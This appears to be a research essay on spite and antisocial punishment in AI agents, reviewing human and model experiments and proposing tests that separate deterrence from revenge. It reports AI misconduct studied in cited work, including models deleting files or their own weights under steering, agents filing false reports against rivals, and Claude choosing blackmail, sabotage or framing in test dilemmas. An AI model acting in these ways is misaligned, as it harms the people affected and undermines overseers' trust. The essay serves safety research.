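Without steering, the model almost never chose to destroy anything. With "pain" steering it often did, but it chose to delete its own weights as readily as the user's photos. That looks more like general destructiveness than a wish to make someone else worse off. Random steering also had some effect, so part of the increase may come from disruption to the model.

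### What a prompted game can show

A model's choice in a game is evidence of how it behaves with that prompt. If the choice reflects a lasting disposition, it should stay the same when researchers change only the wording, and should change when they alter payoffs relevant to the supposed motive. The Qwen models do badly on the first test, and Liu and colleagues' models on the second. A model may also recognise a famous experiment and repeat what was in its training data about how people behave or should behave.

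Language models can have stable preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that they make strong and consistent choices about how to spend their time, and avoid tedious work when they can. Some of these preferences seem to serve no purpose developers intended. Developers therefore cannot rule out spite just because nobody trained models for it, although disliking tedious work is very different from wanting to harm someone.

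It is also unclear how much a model's stated preferences affect what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between the two, but also reports that models do worse work for causes they have probably learned to avoid. When a prompt said that good work would help a harmful cause, the model's work won only 40.5 percent of comparisons with work from an ordinary competition prompt. This is a little like the behavior of the passengers in Cologne who declined to help someone who had dropped litter. The worse work may reflect a habit of not assisting with harm, without any wish to punish.

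The experiments on the most recent models, by Baltaji and Varshney and by Wu and Shi, never let a model harm a cooperator at a loss to itself, so they do not show whether those models would use antisocial punishment. A better test for spite would let a model secretly harm others, including cooperators, at a real loss to its own task.

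## How can cooperation be selected for without selecting for spite?

Developers who want cooperative agents can restrict punishment, change the task, give agents other ways to deal with free riders, or change the training. Most of the evidence on the first three comes from people and may not carry over to AI agents. Teo's language models, for example, contributed less when they could punish.

### Paying punishers and restricting their targets

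Punishing usually leaves the punisher worse off, so a group might try to encourage it by paying punishers. Alam and Rai (2025) tested this with American participants in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*. One player, the "dictator", received $20 and either kept it all or gave half to a second player. A third player could then take $5 or $10 from the dictator. In some versions, the third player earned a bonus for taking the money, whether or not the dictator had shared.

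In the first experiment, 950 dictators each made one decision. About 58 percent shared when there was no punisher and 59 percent when the punisher was unpaid, but only 49 percent when the punisher was paid.

The second experiment had 668 participants and ran for 12 rounds, with a bonus of 5 cents per punishment. Payment made punishers harsher towards everyone:

| | Unpaid punishers | Paid punishers |
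|---|---|---|
| Punished a dictator who kept everything | 51% | 72% |
| Punished a dictator who shared | 8% | 23% |

At these rates, a dictator facing a $10 fine would earn an average of $5.70 more by keeping the money than by sharing it if the punisher was unpaid, and $5.10 more if the punisher was paid. Paying punishers therefore slightly reduced the financial advantage of keeping the money. Yet dictators shared less when punishers were paid, starting in the first round with paid punishers, before they had seen how those punishers behaved.

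In the third experiment, a program fined each of the 994 dictators $10 whenever they kept everything and never when they shared, so they ended up with $10 either way. Sharing became more common over eight rounds, but it remained lower among dictators who believed the punisher was paid, and the gap did not visibly narrow.

Alam and Rai think that paying punishers obscures what a fine means. A fine shows disapproval of selfishness when the punisher gains nothing from it, but someone who profits from fines might impose one on anybody. Among other participants, 72 percent of those who imagined playing with a paid punisher thought the game was about maximising earnings, compared with 53 percent of those who imagined an unpaid one.

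A further experiment tested a remedy on 1,011 new dictators, some of whom were told that the punisher could fine only people who kept everything. On the usual reading of the regression, this rule multiplied the odds of sharing by about 3.3 when punishers were paid and 1.5 when they were not. It also removed almost all the difference between paid and unpaid punishers.

Such a rule works only if someone trustworthy can tell what the target did and can stop punishers from breaking the rule. People may also not see the need for one. When 399 people in the second player's position could choose their punisher, 42.5 percent chose a paid one, 24.5 percent an unpaid one and 33 percent none. Those who chose a paid punisher with the larger fine could expect $4.73, compared with $5.84 with no punisher.

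Rewarding punishers had the opposite effect on Dasgupta and Musolesi's trained agents, which cooperated only when they gained by punishing defectors. But those agents earned nothing for punishing a cooperator, while Alam and Rai's punishers earned the same bonus no matter whom they fined. Developers who reward punishment should therefore make the reward depend on what the target did.

### When AI agents report one another

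Checking what the target did is harder when the information comes from competitors. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, let language models report one another for breaking rules in three simulations. The agents marketed competing products in one, ran competing chatbot services in another, and fished a shared lake in the third. In one set of runs, half the agents had been trained further on bad advice and insecure code, and the other half on good advice and secure code. This training was unrelated to the simulations.

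At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, the system removed rule-abiding agents almost as fast as rule-breakers. This false reporting resembles antisocial punishment, but it is selfish rather than spiteful because removing a competitor helps the accuser.

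Having a small language model check each report improved the results in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent. Removing anyone whose report failed the check worked very well in some cases, but it also punished honest mistakes, and in one case the system did worse than chance. The most consistent method kept a score of each agent's reliability:

(2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

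Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. Every agent starts with a score of two thirds. If k is 3, an agent with five accurate and five false reports drops to 0.13. If false reports counted only as much as accurate ones, its score would be 0.54. An agent therefore cannot easily make up for false accusations by mixing in true ones.

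This method ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 cases. When an agent makes false reports, the method gives that agent's later reports less weight but never removes the agent. However, it relies on a checker that a capable agent might learn to fool.

### Changing the task

In the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents mostly told the truth. An agent that overfished left less for everyone, so even a selfish agent benefited from reporting the right culprit. When the researchers told agents to win at all costs, they filed false reports there too. A task's incentives can therefore direct punishment at the right targets, but instructions can override those incentives.

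*Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, by Enrique Fatas and Guillermo Mateu, provides better evidence that the task matters. In Valencia, 116 students played in fixed groups of four, for 20 rounds without punishment and then 20 with it. Each student received 50 units a round. In the ordinary game, the payoff was

πᵢ = 50 − gᵢ + 0.5(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

and in the other game it was

πᵢ = 50 − gᵢ + 2 × (the smallest contribution in the group)

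If everyone contributes everything, each player earns 100 in either game. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the low contributor earns 125 in the ordinary game but only 50 in the other, where the three contributors earn nothing. Each additional unit contributed returns half a unit to the contributor in the ordinary game, while in the other game it returns two units to the lowest contributor, until that player catches up with the next lowest. Nobody can profit from free riding in the second game, but contributing is risky for anyone who doubts that the others will contribute.

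| | Ordinary game | Smallest contribution counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public good provided without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 53% |
| Public good provided with punishment | 60% | 83% |
| How often players punished lower contributors | 48% | 34% |
| How often players punished higher contributors | 33% | 8% |
| Gain in earnings without punishment, as a share of the maximum | 41% | 46% |
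| Gain in earnings with punishment | 18% | 69% |

Punishment raised contributions in both games, but in the ordinary game it destroyed more than the extra contributions were worth. Eleven of the 15 groups in that game earned less with punishment, while 11 of the 14 groups in the other game earned more. In the ordinary game, people who had contributed more than the rest of their group tended to contribute less in the next round. High contributors in the other game did not, which gave the lowest contributors time to catch up.

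The experiment took place in one city. The punishment condition always came second, so experience may explain some of the improvement. Not every task can make a group's output depend on its weakest member, and a group that works this way loses everything if one member breaks down or sets out to cause harm. Developers can use such tasks to train agents for work that does depend on everybody, but those agents will not have learned to resist the temptation to free-ride.

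### Groups that members can leave

People can also choose which rules to live under. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 12 participants chose at the start of each of 30 rounds between a group that allowed rewards and fines and a group that allowed neither. This is the design that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues later used with language models. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European cities. These are results from the final round of the original experiment and four of the replications:

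| | Chose the group with sanctions | Contribution with / without sanctions, out of 20 | Earnings with / without sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 / 3.2 | 51.4 / 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 / 2.0 | 50.1 / 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 / 1.3 | 45.3 / 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 / 2.4 | 45.8 / 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 / 2.2 | 42.6 / 41.3 |

Five of the seven cities met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings was not statistically significant.

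Sanctions lowered earnings at first. In the opening rounds of the original experiment, people in the group with sanctions earned 36.7 tokens a round, compared with 42.6 in the group without them. In Valencia, the group with sanctions did not pull ahead until after round 10. Only about a fifth of high contributors punished anyone, and the rest relied on others to do it.

The freedom to leave may have helped as much as the fines. A free rider who resented being fined could move to the other group instead of retaliating, and cooperators could find one another. But because people could choose their group, the table compares groups with different kinds of members, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of fines, rewards and free movement. The members also still decided whom to fine, so the experiment did not replace private punishment with a court or a police force.

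A real central authority removes the need for individuals to retaliate, but somebody has to control it, and Baltaji and Varshney's GPT-5.6 Luna leaders were more lenient toward free riders who offered them money. Letting agents choose their partners individually also has a drawback. Pleasant and Barclay found that people attack generous rivals more when competing to be chosen.

Rewards avoid the destruction that fines cause. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment, each player would earn 40 tokens a round if nobody contributed and 52 if everybody contributed everything. GPT-4o agents, which never punished anyone, earned 48.1. The o3-mini agents at high effort contributed almost as much but earned only 37.0, less than the 40 they would have earned if none of them had contributed. Their contributions alone would have earned them about 47.5, so each lost roughly 10 tokens a round to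 fines.

A disadvantage of rewards is that somebody has to keep providing them. Rewards take the most resources when everyone cooperates, whereas a credible threat of punishment then takes almost none. Agents could also agree to reward each other regardless of how much they contribute.

### Changing the training

Macé and colleagues suggest several changes to training that might prevent spite from developing. They offer arguments for them but no experiments.

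The simplest way is to select agents by their own scores, not by how they rank against others. Agents then gain nothing from harm that only lowers a rival's score, though they can still gain from harm that brings them resources, as Perolat and colleagues' orchard agents did.

Developers who need to compare agents can instead add a reward for benefiting others. Suppose an agent's score is its lead over a rival. Giving up 1 point to remove 3 from the rival then raises the score by 2. If developers add w points for each point the rival holds, the same attack changes the score by 3(1 − w) − 1, so it lowers the score once w exceeds two thirds. The reward for a rival's point can therefore be smaller than the reward for the agent's own. But an agent rewarded for another's success may also help that agent in ways that harm third parties, for example by keeping prices high for customers.

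Macé and colleagues would also replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, in which a reputation for recklessness is useful. They make an exception for debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Developers will be reluctant to drop a competitive task unless a cooperative one produces equally capable agents.

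When agents learn from human examples, developers can filter out those in which people retaliate for no benefit, or tell the people who provide examples how to handle conflict. How the examples depict people's character may also matter. *Social Priors* (2026) trained language models to see their users as either prosocial or antisocial. It reports that models with the antisocial view expected less reciprocity and sent less to people and to AI assistants, but did not send less to a random device with the same record. A filter that catches only scenes of revenge could miss text that teaches a model to expect people to be antisocial. But filtering too much could leave a model unable to recognise real exploitation.

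Finally, developers can search for situations that provoke spite and penalise the spiteful response. The search would expose harsh punishment strategies, such as grim trigger, that ordinary training never sets off.

The difficulty is that an agent may learn to behave well only in situations like those the search turned up. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, ran into this problem with a different fault. In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The researchers trained copies of the model on different material and measured how often they still misbehaved:

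| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | about 1% |
| A small set of conversations advising people about their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations contained only 3 million tokens, or word fragments, compared with about 85 million in the largest set of dilemmas. They hardly resembled the test, because a person faced the temptation and the AI only gave advice. Yet the model trained on them also did best in a separate, broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19 percent.

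In another experiment, training on documents about those values and on stories of admirable AI characters reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Such improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning.

If spite behaves the same way, teaching a model to talk someone out of pointless revenge could work better than penalising every vengeful move in a public goods game. Nobody has tested this. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning bad behaviour that its training rewards, so good stories are unlikely to make up for a training environment that rewards sabotage.

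### Would an agent without spite be easy to exploit?

A rival can repeatedly exploit an agent that never punishes and never stops cooperating, and if people build only gentle agents, harsher ones may get better deals. Macé and colleagues accept that reducing spite carries this risk, but they expect the effect to be small because rivals may not know how spiteful an agent is, or may commit to a strategy before finding out. They also expect reducing spite to matter most for AI systems that have already failed to adopt human goals, and people would lose little if others exploited those systems.

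The weakest part of this reply is the claim that rivals won't know which agents are gentle. They will know if developers publish their training methods or if agents can inspect one another.

An agent can deter theft with a policy of punishing it, without wishing to harm the thief. A thief who expects to lose more than they gain has a reason not to steal, whatever the victim feels. An agent can also protect itself by refusing to deal with the thief again. Macé and colleagues say developers should prevent punishment meant to make the offender suffer, as opposed to punishment meant to deter.

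But a desire for revenge commits people to carrying out their threats even when punishing is no longer worthwhile. An agent without this desire has to bind itself in advance to do so, and Macé and colleagues think such a commitment may be difficult to train in practice.

It may also be difficult to train an agent to punish without training it to want to hurt those it punishes. If every punishment in training is public and the same agents keep meeting, an agent that wants to deter theft and one that wants to hurt thieves can behave identically and earn the same reward. Training can favour the first agent only if it includes cases where the two would act differently.

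What a model learns before it is trained to punish could also affect which motive it acquires. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Developers might therefore be able to teach a model that punishment exists to prevent harm before training it to punish. The result makes it plausible that training can separate the motives, but the researchers did not test punishment.

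### Telling deterrence from spite

In people, deterrence and revenge usually occur together. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, separated them by letting 111 men in Zurich punish others, sometimes in secret. Each man entrusted money to another player, who returned none, a quarter or half of what they had received. The man could then spend up to 5 francs to make that player lose twice what he spent. In half of the 54 games, the other player would never find out about the punishment. In some games a computer chose how much to return, so nobody was to blame.

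The men punished most when the other player would learn of it, which suggests they wanted to send a message. But they also punished unfair players in secret, and did so more when the player had made the choice than when the computer had, so some of this punishment was revenge. A few men punished players who had returned half. They spent about the same amount whether or not the target would find out, which suggests they wanted to do damage rather than change anyone's behaviour.

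Asking the men about their motives would have missed much of this. They rated retribution only 1.75 out of 5 on average as a reason for punishing, and these ratings did not predict who punished in secret. Developers should not rely on an AI agent's account of its own motives either.

A similar test for AI agents could let another player take 10 points that an agent needs for its own task. The agent could then spend some of its remaining points to make that player lose more. Researchers would vary how many points the agent must spend, who finds out, whether the players will meet again and what the other player did. They would tell the agent that its rank does not matter, and make sure that losing points does not prevent the other player from stealing again.

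| Situation | An agent that wants to deter | An agent that wants revenge | A generally spiteful agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target stole, will find out and will meet the agent again | Punishes if this prevents larger losses | Punishes | Harms the target |
| Punishing becomes more expensive | Stops when the price exceeds the losses it would prevent | Stops when revenge is no longer worth the price to it | Stops when the harm is no longer worth the price to it |
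| Nobody knows, before or afterwards, that the agent can punish | Does not punish | Punishes | Harms the target |
| The players will not meet again, and nobody else will hear of it | Does not punish, unless it committed itself in advance | Punishes | Harms the target |
| A computer took the points for the target | Does not punish | Does not punish | Harms the target |
| The target cooperated | Does not punish | Does not punish | Harms the target |
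| The agent can block the next theft without hurting anyone | Blocks it | Blocks it and still punishes | Harms the target anyway |

Varying both the points an agent must give up to punish and the future contact it expects is the best way to tell deterrence from revenge. Suppose each theft takes 10 points from the agent, and punishing the thief once prevents all later thefts. An agent that wants to deter should be willing to give up at most 10 points when it expects one more theft, and at most 30 when it expects three. An agent that wants revenge should be willing to give up about the same number in both cases, because the original offence is the same.

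An agent that has committed itself to punishing every thief may punish even in a final meeting to keep its word, and would then look vengeful. Secrecy matters because the agent has no such reason to punish when nobody could have known about the commitment.

An agent that mechanically follows a rule such as "punish unfairness" could also be mistaken for a vengeful one. Liu and colleagues' language models may have been following such a rule when they punished a one-point advantage almost regardless of how much they lost by doing so. Researchers could test for this by removing the option to fine the thief and leaving a less obvious way to hurt the thief. An agent that wants revenge should look for another way to get it, while one that only follows the rule should carry on with its task.

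A capable model may suspect that a "secret" punishment is part of a test, so the researchers would need versions of the test that look like ordinary work and include punishment as an incidental option. They should also keep some versions out of training. Otherwise they would repeat the mistake Kutasov and colleagues describe, in which a model learns to pass the test and the test no longer detects the problem.
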